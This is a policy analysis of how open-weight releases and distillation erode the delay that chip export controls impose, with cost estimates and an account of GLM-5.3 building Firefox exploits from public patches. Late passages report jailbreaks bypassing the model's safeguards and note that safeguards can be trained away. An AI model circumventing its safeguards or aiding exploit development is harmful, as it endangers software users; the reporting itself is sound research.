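# How open-weight releases and distillation shorten the delay that chip controls impose

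## What chip controls delay, and what weights and outputs pass on

Chip controls are government rules on who may buy or rent the processors that train and run advanced AI models. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022 to slow the country's AI development. A company without enough chips takes longer to train a model that can, for instance, break into well-defended computer networks, which gives the owners of those networks time to prepare. The delay is the time from when the first model has such an ability to when the restricted company can use that ability too.

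Another developer can shorten the delay by letting anyone download a model that has the ability. The restricted company can also shorten it through distillation, which means asking any model that has the ability many questions and training its own model on the answers.

### Training a model and running it

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is used once, to produce the model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Inference compute is used each time the finished model responds to a request.

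Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well. Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, has 235 billion weights. At two bytes each, they make a file of about 470 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Alibaba put that file online, making Qwen3-235B an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

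The same model shows how much more compute training takes than a single answer. Epoch AI estimates that its training took $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. For each token it handles (a word or a piece of one), the model uses 22 billion of its weights, and a common rule of thumb allows two operations per weight used. A thousand-token answer then takes about $4.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP, so the training run used as much compute as about 110 billion such answers. A single user therefore needs very little compute, but a company with a very large number of users does reach such totals. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute goes to inference for this reason.

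*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model works through vast amounts of text, including much of the public internet, and learns to predict what comes next. Post-training then refines the model. For example, a developer might give it expert solutions to programming problems to imitate, then set it new problems and reward the attempts whose code passes the tests.

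Many developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models instead. Customers' software reaches these closed models through an API, an interface that takes a request and returns the model's answer. For example, an accounting program might send the text of an invoice to Anthropic's Claude and receive a list of the amounts due. The customer gets only text, and the weights stay on the servers of Anthropic or a cloud company such as Amazon.

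### What the United States restricts

In October 2022, according to Sastry and colleagues, the United States barred the sale of the most important AI chips to Chinese organizations and put strict limits on the equipment and software for making them. The rules left out consumer products such as gaming chips. Without the limits on equipment, China would replace the missing imports sooner. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to improve considerably by 2030 but not catch up with Nvidia, largely because the controls restrict what it most needs to grow.

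US chip controls changed during 2026. Since January 15, the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but has since stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The license requirement also applies to Chinese companies abroad, as the department restated in May, and a rule of November 19 extends it to chips for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to them. The November rule also deleted the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January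 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Congress is close to banning sales to China of Blackwell chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye worked out Horinger's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's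 sales figures to estimate which chips filled the racks. The comparison is between single sites, so it leaves out whatever Chinese companies rent abroad, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* lists the site's rated speed as $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ eight-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. By a rough calculation, a run of that size would occupy all of Horinger for about three months if it used eight-bit arithmetic and got 40% of the rated speed. Colossus 2, at the same efficiency, would finish in under a week. Such a run is therefore possible in China, but during those three months the site could not serve customers or run the many smaller experiments that come before a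 good large run. Chip controls thus delay a capability by making training take longer and displace other work.

### Why the controls do not reach a finished model

Two companies cannot use the same chip at the same moment, and whoever holds a chip can cut off a user. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for governing AI through compute on these two properties. They rate compute high on how easily authorities can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it. They rate trained models low on detection and measurement, and medium on denying access.

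A trained model is information, which is hard to contain once it is released. RSA, an encryption algorithm, is a historical example. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to it in the 1970s. A developer pays for a training run once, and the resulting weights can then be copied without repeating the run. A rule that makes training expensive therefore does not affect someone who downloads the weights instead of training a model.

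A developer can keep the file private, which is presumably why the rating for keeping people away is medium and not low. Hackers or insiders may still steal it, though, and even if they don't, a customer who receives the model's answers through an API can store them. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. CNAS points out that this requires no access to the teacher's weights, so the defenses that American companies have built around those weights do not stop it. The teacher also produces its answers on its provider's chips, so the student's developer, which is short of compute, needs less of its own.

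A model's weights are more useful than a record of its answers because they provide an exact copy of the model. Recorded answers are only training data, so a developer who has them still needs a student model worth training and the chips to train it.

Chip controls can still limit the use of finished models at scale, because serving a downloaded model to millions of people, or running a great many copies of it at once, takes a large data center full of chips. Sastry and colleagues think authorities could detect the actors with the most inference capacity. But a single copy needs so little hardware that they think finding the computer running it would be extremely difficult.

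### Delaying a capability and keeping a lead

People who defend chip controls may have either of two goals, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. The first is to delay a rival's access to a fixed capability, which is a defined ability, such as breaking into a given test network, that stays the same while models improve. The second is to keep a frontier-relative lead, which is how far a rival's best model trails the best model in the world at the same moment.

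DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights, is an example. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests into a single score, the May 28, 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 141.8. That was about level with the 141.0 of OpenAI's o3-mini, released four months earlier on January 31. But OpenAI had released the larger o3 in April, with a score of 146.8, so DeepSeek had reached o3-mini's level without closing the gap with OpenAI.

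Suppose a rival always stays exactly six months behind. The controls look like a lasting success if we measure the lead, which never shrinks, but they delay the rival's access to any given capability by only six months. After that, the rival has it for good. The value of the delay depends on what happens during it. If software companies use the time to find and repair the flaws that the new models can exploit, a short delay may prevent most of the harm. If the capability is help with building a biological weapon, and no defense will be ready within the year, a six-month delay mostly postpones the problem.

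The actual gap has been about this size. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed the American frontier in general ability by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Because that period included chip controls, open-weight releases and distillation, we can't use these figures to determine how much the controls lengthened the gap or how much the other two shortened it.

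A faster leader also affects the two goals differently. If American laboratories speed up and Chinese ones keep their pace, the lead and the delay on each capability both grow, but the Chinese laboratories still reach each capability on the same date as they would have anyway. The added delay protects people only if defenders use the earlier American models during the extra months.

### Two kinds of denied actor

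Compute denial means keeping an actor from getting the chips it needs to train or run advanced models. Its effects depend heavily on the actor, and two cases differ enough to need separate treatment throughout.

One is a well-funded laboratory that is short of chips, such as DeepSeek or its Chinese competitor Moonshot. CNAS judges that Chinese developers have the talent, energy and data to rival American companies, but that the controls have left them with a large and growing deficit in compute. They try to make up for it by smuggling chips, using foreign hardware remotely and buying Chinese-made processors. Such a laboratory can train a large model by itself, but the controls delay it. Because it has engineers and some chips, it can use both published weights and recorded answers to shorten the delay.

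The other is a small group with almost no compute, such as a criminal gang or a few extremists with a rented server. Such a group could not afford a frontier training run even if chips were sold without restriction, so export controls make little difference to it. The cost of training holds it back, and that barrier may last for years, until better methods and cheaper hardware lower the cost enough. Downloading published weights removes the barrier immediately. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance works less well against small deployments, especially where weights are freely available, and add that post-training, which takes little compute, can make a model less safe.

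Distillation gives the small group less direct help, because the group has no strong student model to train and little to train it on. But the group may still benefit indirectly. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale, and all three publish open-weight models. When a laboratory short of chips gains a capability by distilling a closed model and then releases its own model's weights, the small group can use that capability on its rented server.

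## How to calculate the delay with and without the two routes

Even without open-weight releases or distillation, the delay from chip controls would eventually end, because training keeps getting cheaper. Training a model to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce a simple account of who can train which models, and when. We can derive a short formula for the delay from that account, then add distillation and open-weight releases to it.

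### Why followers catch up while leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues start from the money that a company spends on training compute. An investment of $i$ dollars buys $f_h(i)$ operations, and training with that many operations produces a model with performance $p = f_a(f_h(i))$. Both functions rise over time, $f_h$ because better chips provide more operations per dollar, and $f_a$ because better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

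A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access and performance effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, who all want a "Capability X" that appears once a model is good enough. The large investor reaches it first, the company some time later and the individual last. By then the large investor has much better models. They conclude that capabilities spread to followers over time, but that leaders can stay ahead and keep discovering new capabilities first. The access effect therefore ends the delay on a fixed capability, while the performance effect preserves the lead.

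The lead shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders have gained little from improvements since. But leaders have increased their spending faster than others and tend to keep their best methods secret, which widens the lead.

For most of their argument, Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. When they drop this assumption, they warn that publishing an advanced model's weights causes the "immediate, irreversible diffusion" of its capabilities. Their curves are conceptual and don't show how long diffusion takes when the weights aren't published, so we need a few more assumptions to calculate the delay in months.

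### From a compute gap to a delay

Suppose the first developer used $C$ FLOP to train a model with some fixed capability, and the denied actor can put only $C/R$ into a training run of its own. An actor with a tenth of the compute has $R = 10$. If training becomes more efficient by a factor $g$ each year, the same capability takes only $C/g^t$ FLOP after $t$ years. Meanwhile the actor's compute grows by a factor $h$ each year, to $(C/R)h^t$. The actor can train the model once the two amounts are equal:

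$$\frac{C}{R}\,h^t = \frac{C}{g^t}, \quad\text{so}\quad (gh)^t = R$$

Taking logarithms gives the delay in years:

$$D = \frac{\ln R}{\ln(gh)}$$

The delay depends on the gap $R$ but not on the size of the original training run. Because $R$ is inside a logarithm, each tenfold increase in $R$ adds the same number of months. Chip controls can lengthen the delay by leaving the actor with fewer chips at the start, which raises $R$, and by slowing the rate at which it adds chips, which lowers $h$.

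The factor $g$ covers better training methods and data. Cheaper hardware belongs in $h$, because it lets the actor buy more operations with the same money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that gain at a factor of about 1.3 a year.

Distillation reduces the compute that the actor needs. If it does so by a factor $m$, called a compute multiplier, the delay becomes:

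$$D_{\text{distillation}} = \frac{\ln(R/m)}{\ln(gh)}$$

A multiplier of 3 thus helps the actor as much as having three times the compute. But the actor has to wait for access to the teacher and then train the student, so the delay is at least the wait for access plus the training time, even if $m$ is larger than $R$ and the formula gives a negative number. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a round figure for a new training run.

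An open-weight release makes both calculations irrelevant. The actor waits until someone releases an open-weight model that matches the first one (the release lag, $L$), then takes some time to set the model up and adjust it to its purpose (the adaptation time, $A$). The delay is $L + A$, which does not depend on the actor's own compute, provided that the actor has enough to run and adapt the model.

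An actor that can choose will take whichever route is quickest. If $a$ is the wait for access to the teacher and $T$ is the training time, the whole calculation is:

$$D = \min\left\{\frac{\ln R}{\ln(gh)},\;\; \max\left(a+T,\ \frac{\ln(R/m)}{\ln(gh)}\right),\;\; L+A\right\}$$

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that $g = 3$ and $h = 1.5$. The actor's position then improves by a factor of $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$ each year. With a tenfold compute gap, the delay is $\ln 10 / \ln 4.5 \approx 1.53$ years, or about 18 months. With a hundredfold gap, it is about 37 months.

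Suppose the actor distills a closed model and gets a multiplier of 3. This removes $\ln 3/\ln 4.5 \approx 0.73$ years, or about 9 months, from either delay. The 18-month delay falls to about 10 months, and the 37-month delay falls to 28.

If a company instead releases the weights of a matching model after four months, and adapting it takes a few days, both delays fall to about four months.

Distillation shortens the delay by a fixed amount, while an open release caps it. If a government tightens its controls until the gap grows from tenfold to a hundredfold, it adds about 18 months to the delay, whether or not the actor distills. But if a matching open-weight model comes out after four months, the tightening adds nothing.

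The difference is largest for the small group with a rented server. If it has a millionth of the first developer's compute, the formula gives a delay of about nine years, and distillation with the same multiplier shortens that by only nine months. The open release cuts the delay to four months, the same as for a large laboratory. With these values of $g$ and $h$, a release after four months helps anyone who has less than about 60% of the first developer's compute.

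### How fast training becomes more efficient

The value of 3 for $g$ is also a well-known estimate. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere found in 2024 that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. More recent estimates range from less than 2 to about 60. Tadepalli (2026) needed a similar rate to forecast AI progress in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and found that existing estimates disagreed more about this rate than about any other input.

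Patel and Han (2026) give a low figure in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. From the oldest combination to the newest, efficiency rose by an average factor of 1.57 a year, mostly because of better data. Patel and Han say this may be too low for large models, because their biggest runs used $10^{19}$ FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4, and some improvements help only at scale. They also left out post-training and text written by other models.

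*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined this dependence on scale directly by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, the paper estimates that efficiency improved by a factor of 3,360 in 11 years, or a factor of about 2.1 a year. For a run of only $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be just twentyfold, or a factor of about 1.3 a year. These figures are uncertain because the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. If the pattern is right, however, actors with little compute have a smaller $g$ than the leaders, and the nine years calculated for the small group are too few.

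*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets a higher figure. It combines the scores of 179 existing models on many tests into one capability scale, and writes capability as $k \ln F + b$, where $F$ is training compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. To find $k$, it uses three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. With $k = 0.168$, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. That factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, because $k$ differs so much between the three families. But the estimate suits the formula here because it leaves out distilled models, and distillation has its own term, $m$.

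*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. For each of several scores on a broad index of tests, Scher measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach that score fell over time. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

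A commenter objected that Scher's data included models such as Grok 3, which had used a lot of compute for their ability and so were easy to beat. Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B and reran the analysis. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. But the rates for individual scores in the original analysis ranged from about 2 to 30,000, so any single number deserves little confidence. Scher's overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

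Scher asks how soon someone else can reach the same level with less compute, which is the right question for a fixed capability. But Scher's analysis deliberately includes distilled models, so anyone who uses 60 for $g$ and also divides $R$ by $m$ counts some of the benefit of distillation twice.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews most of this evidence and guesses that $g$ is about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and expects to revise the guess. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that $g$ was about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The ends of Ho's interval seem reasonable as low and high values for the example.

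Falling prices for AI answers are easier to find than these estimates but can't replace them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of test performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That decline reflects competition and better hardware as well as better methods, and it applies to the cost of running models, not training them. The two costs can move in opposite directions. Tadepalli notes that developers can train a small model for longer than usual to make it cheaper to run. The price per answer then falls because the developer used more training compute.

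### How much the result depends on these values

The table gives the delay in months for $h = 1.5$ and no matching open release. It leaves out the minimum time that distillation takes.

| Yearly efficiency gain, $g$ | $R = 10$ | $R = 10$, $m = 3$ | $R = 100$ | $R = 100$, $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 50 | 38 |
| 3 | 18 | 10 | 37 | 28 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 10 |

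Across Ho's interval, the delay from a tenfold gap falls from just over two years when $g = 2$ to about six months when $g = 50$. The time that distillation saves shrinks in proportion, from 12 months to three. An open release after four months shortens the delay by 21 months when $g = 2$ but by only about two months when $g = 50$.

The two routes therefore shorten the delay most if training efficiency improves slowly. If it improves very quickly, chip controls delay a fixed capability only briefly, even when nobody releases weights or distills. If that trend continues until a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute will probably no longer be feasible, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

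When $g = 50$ and the gap is tenfold, the delay appears shorter with distillation than with the open release, at about three months rather than four. But if training the student takes three months and getting access to the teacher takes another month or more, the minimum time for distillation is at least four months, and the actor does at least as well to wait for the open weights.

Within a plausible range, the growth rate of the actor's compute affects the delay less. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that AI compute capacity overall grew by a factor of 2.6. If the denied actor's compute grew as fast, its delay from a tenfold gap with $g = 3$ would be 13 months instead of 18. If the controls stopped that growth, the delay would be 25 months.

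### Where the formula is weak

DeepSeek's R1 allows a rough check. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which came close to it on some tests, about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and makes a speculative guess of $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1, so DeepSeek seems to have used about a tenth of the compute. Even with $g = 10$, four months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.2, leaving a factor of almost five unexplained.

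Distillation may account for some of it. The guess for o1 may also be too high, or R1 may have been weaker than o1 outside those tests. Progress may also come in jumps, which a smooth yearly rate doesn't capture. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models' gains on some tests were equivalent to using about ten times the compute, and others had good reason to try the approach once OpenAI had shown that it worked.

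The denied actor also may not share the world's average $g$. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers keep many of their methods secret. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method's benefits may not show up in small experiments, so an actor with little compute may not recognize a good idea. Chip controls might then lower the actor's $g$ as well as its $h$. Experiments also use a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. An actor with just enough compute for the final run might therefore not have enough for the experiments that precede it.

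The multiplier $m$ probably differs between skills. When developers trained Qwen models on R1's answers, the apparent saving in compute was far larger on a mathematics test than on a science test. A multiplier measured on school mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how soon a rival could break into a given network.

$R$ can change too, but only for capabilities that nobody has reached yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If the actor's compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap becomes a 33-fold gap after one year. With $g = 3$, the delay would be 28 months for a capability that first appears then, compared with 18 months for one that appears today. Ho doubts that the gap in total compute has changed much so far, but thinks the American data center boom could widen it over the next two or three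 years.

Chip controls may also affect the ceiling set by an open release. Several laboratories that release strong open-weight models are Chinese and short of chips, so tighter controls might slow their releases and raise $L$. The example treats the four months as fixed.

$D$ is the time until the actor has one working copy of the model. Using the model at scale still takes many chips, so the controls can limit the actor even after the delay ends.

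## What an open-weight release makes free and what still takes chips

Someone who downloads published weights can skip the original training run, but still needs hardware to hold and run the model, and to train it further if they want to. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, can be used to compare the compute these uses need with the compute needed for the original training.

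GLM-5.2 builds on an earlier model, GLM-5. Z.ai pre-trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 40 billion of its weights for each token, according to Business Wire. Training takes about six operations per weight used, three times as many as running the model, because the computer must also work out how to change each weight. Pre-training therefore took about

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.85 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.8 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

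This would take about 4.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.82 an hour, so the final calculation alone would cost about $13.5 million. Experiments, staff and later training would add to that.

### Downloading and hosting the model

SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* counts 753,329,940,480 parameters in the published file. At two bytes each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, which can be downloaded over a one-gigabit connection in under three and a half hours with practically no compute.

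To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of AI chips, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. If the downloader rounds each weight to one byte, GLM-5.2 takes up 753 gigabytes and needs at least ten H100s. Ten would leave only 47 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. Cloud companies usually rent H100s in servers of eight, so a practical setup would be two servers, for a total of sixteen chips.

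Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, with the weights stored in a four-bit format. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files total 1.56 terabytes. That is more than the 1.4 terabytes needed at half a byte per parameter, because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. The weights alone therefore fill the memory of twenty H100s rather than eighteen, and in practice the model needs three servers.

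At the SemiAnalysis price, the rent comes to:

| Setup | H100s | Per hour | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 at half a byte per weight, one server | 8 | $23 | $16,000 |
| GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight, weights only | 10 | $28 | $20,000 |
| GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight, two servers | 16 | $45 | $32,000 |
| Kimi K3, weights only | 20 | $56 | $41,000 |
| Kimi K3, three servers | 24 | $68 | $49,000 |

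A well-funded laboratory would hardly notice these sums, and a successful criminal gang could pay them every month. A few extremists could rent a single server for a weekend for about $1,100. That server could run GLM-5.2 if they compressed the model to half a byte per weight, which may make it somewhat less capable. They may not have to compress it themselves, since the download page for its successor, GLM-5.3, links to 37 compressed versions.

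A company that can afford a server may still be unable to get one. SemiAnalysis marked some H100 rental terms as sold out from February to April 2026. But export controls can't reliably stop an order for only ten or twenty chips, and a Chinese company may not need American chips at all, because software already exists to run GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips.

An actor can also use the model through an API instead of hosting it. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The API provider can monitor requests and cut off access, which nobody can do to an actor running a private copy.

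### Adapting and running it

Adapting GLM-5.2 with ten million tokens of a group's own examples would take $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, by the same rule of six operations per token for each weight used. Pre-training took almost three million times as much. Even if the chips ran at a hundredth of the efficiency assumed above, renting them would cost under $500.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Ordinary training methods keep about 16 bytes in memory for every weight, so adapting all of GLM-5.2's weights would take about 150 H100s. Low-rank adaptation, a common shortcut, leaves the published weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the sixteen chips that host the model are probably enough to adapt it too. The group still needs good examples and somebody who knows how to train the model.

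Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards by further training, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Running the model takes similarly little compute. At 115 tokens a second, the speed Z.ai assumed for GLM-5.3 in one of its tests, a single agent writes about 20 million tokens in 48 hours. That takes $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, about one four-millionth of the compute used for pre-training. An agent that also reads long files needs more, perhaps many times more, but still far less than pre-training.

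### How much post-training added to GLM-5.2

A downloader with more resources can do much more than light adaptation. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and released its weights after a two-week hold. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's download page, states that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai published these scores:

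| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known security flaws (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting real flaws (score out of 100) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Exploitation tasks solved, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same, with more time | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Long tasks on a computer's command line (%) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
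| DeepSWE | Long software projects (%) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert knowledge (%) | 54.7 | 62.5 |

The gains were largest in exploiting flaws and in long computer tasks, but much smaller in expert knowledge. Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but the main result has some outside support. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

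Z.ai trained its model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The new hacking ability was therefore less accidental than Z.ai makes it sound when it calls the ability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than the company expected. Another laboratory could presumably try the same training on any published model that is good enough.

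Z.ai hasn't published how much compute the extra training took. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, quotes the company as using "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute". SemiAnalysis reports that engineering improvements made Z.ai's reinforcement learning more than 2.3 times as fast, but that isn't enough to work out the total. If the extra training took a tenth of GLM-5's pre-training compute, renting the chips would cost about $1.4 million at the efficiency assumed above. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, so the same amount of computation could cost several times more.

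Compute may not have been the hardest part to obtain. Interconnects argues that the result depended on practice environments, the infrastructure to run them at scale and skill in combining them, and describes Z.ai as exceptionally good at this work. A small group has none of these, but a laboratory like DeepSeek has the skill. According to Interconnects, Chinese laboratories can also increasingly buy practice environments from the companies that supply American ones.

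For such a laboratory, the adaptation time $A$ in the formula may therefore be a couple of months instead of a few days. Z.ai had advantages over an outsider, since it knew its own model and may have started the work before GLM-5.2 came out. Still, any company could have downloaded GLM-5.2 in June and started the same work. Release-day tests can thus underestimate what a model's weights will make possible, because they can't measure abilities that someone adds later.

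### What GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's security fixes

Test scores don't show whether a model could help an attacker against software that people use. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment on this question with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox web browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it sends the updated browser to users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study a fix to learn about the flaw while users still have the old version. Exploiting the gap used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a closed model.

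The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each Firefox version, they gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and only the information public on the release day. After an opening instruction, the model worked without further help, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It had up to 48 hours to produce a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

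GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute. The researchers used the model through APIs, but at the rental price above, $1,000 would pay for ten H100s for about 35 hours, so an attacker with a private copy could probably do the same work for a similar sum.

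The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that and need enough skill to set it up.

The six successes are also not fully independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions used the same second flaw, which was not yet public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome even after the researchers had spent about another $100,000. They don't find this very reassuring, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

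No API provider refused the requests, although the researchers had described the task as a security exercise. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also found the model's safeguards weak. They bypassed the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result fits what Epoch AI saw.

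A closed model had shown a similar ability earlier. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. The success rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted individual patches, while Epoch AI counted browser versions and let the model choose among the fixes. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

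### From rented servers to a gaming computer

GLM-5.3 is too large for a home computer, so running even one copy takes data center chips. That protection won't last long if smaller models that can run on a gaming chip can soon do the same things. US controls have covered sales of the most powerful gaming chips to China since October 2023, but they can hardly stop somebody from getting a single chip, and nobody needs a cloud company's permission to use one at home.

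In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one high-end gaming chip, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of any kind from six to 12 months earlier. The chip cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the delay in practical use may be somewhat longer.

That result is now more than a year old, but less formal measurements from 2026 are consistent with it. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The score rose from 10 to 47 in the two years to May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes throughout, so almost all of the improvement came from better models.

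The investor Tunguz reports that a still smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above GLM-5.2, with about a twenty-eighth of the parameters. At one byte per weight, it takes up 27 of the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory. Osman (2026) predicted in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* that a model of GLM-5.2's class would run on that chip in roughly 18 months, but judging by this index, Qwen3.8-27B already does.

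But the index is an imperfect measure of danger. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) objects that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of it, and considers it a measure of everyday usefulness. Tunguz points out that small models have memorized less and make up for it by reasoning more, which may work better for programming than for tasks that need obscure facts. Qwen3.8-27B's score therefore doesn't show that it could repeat what GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

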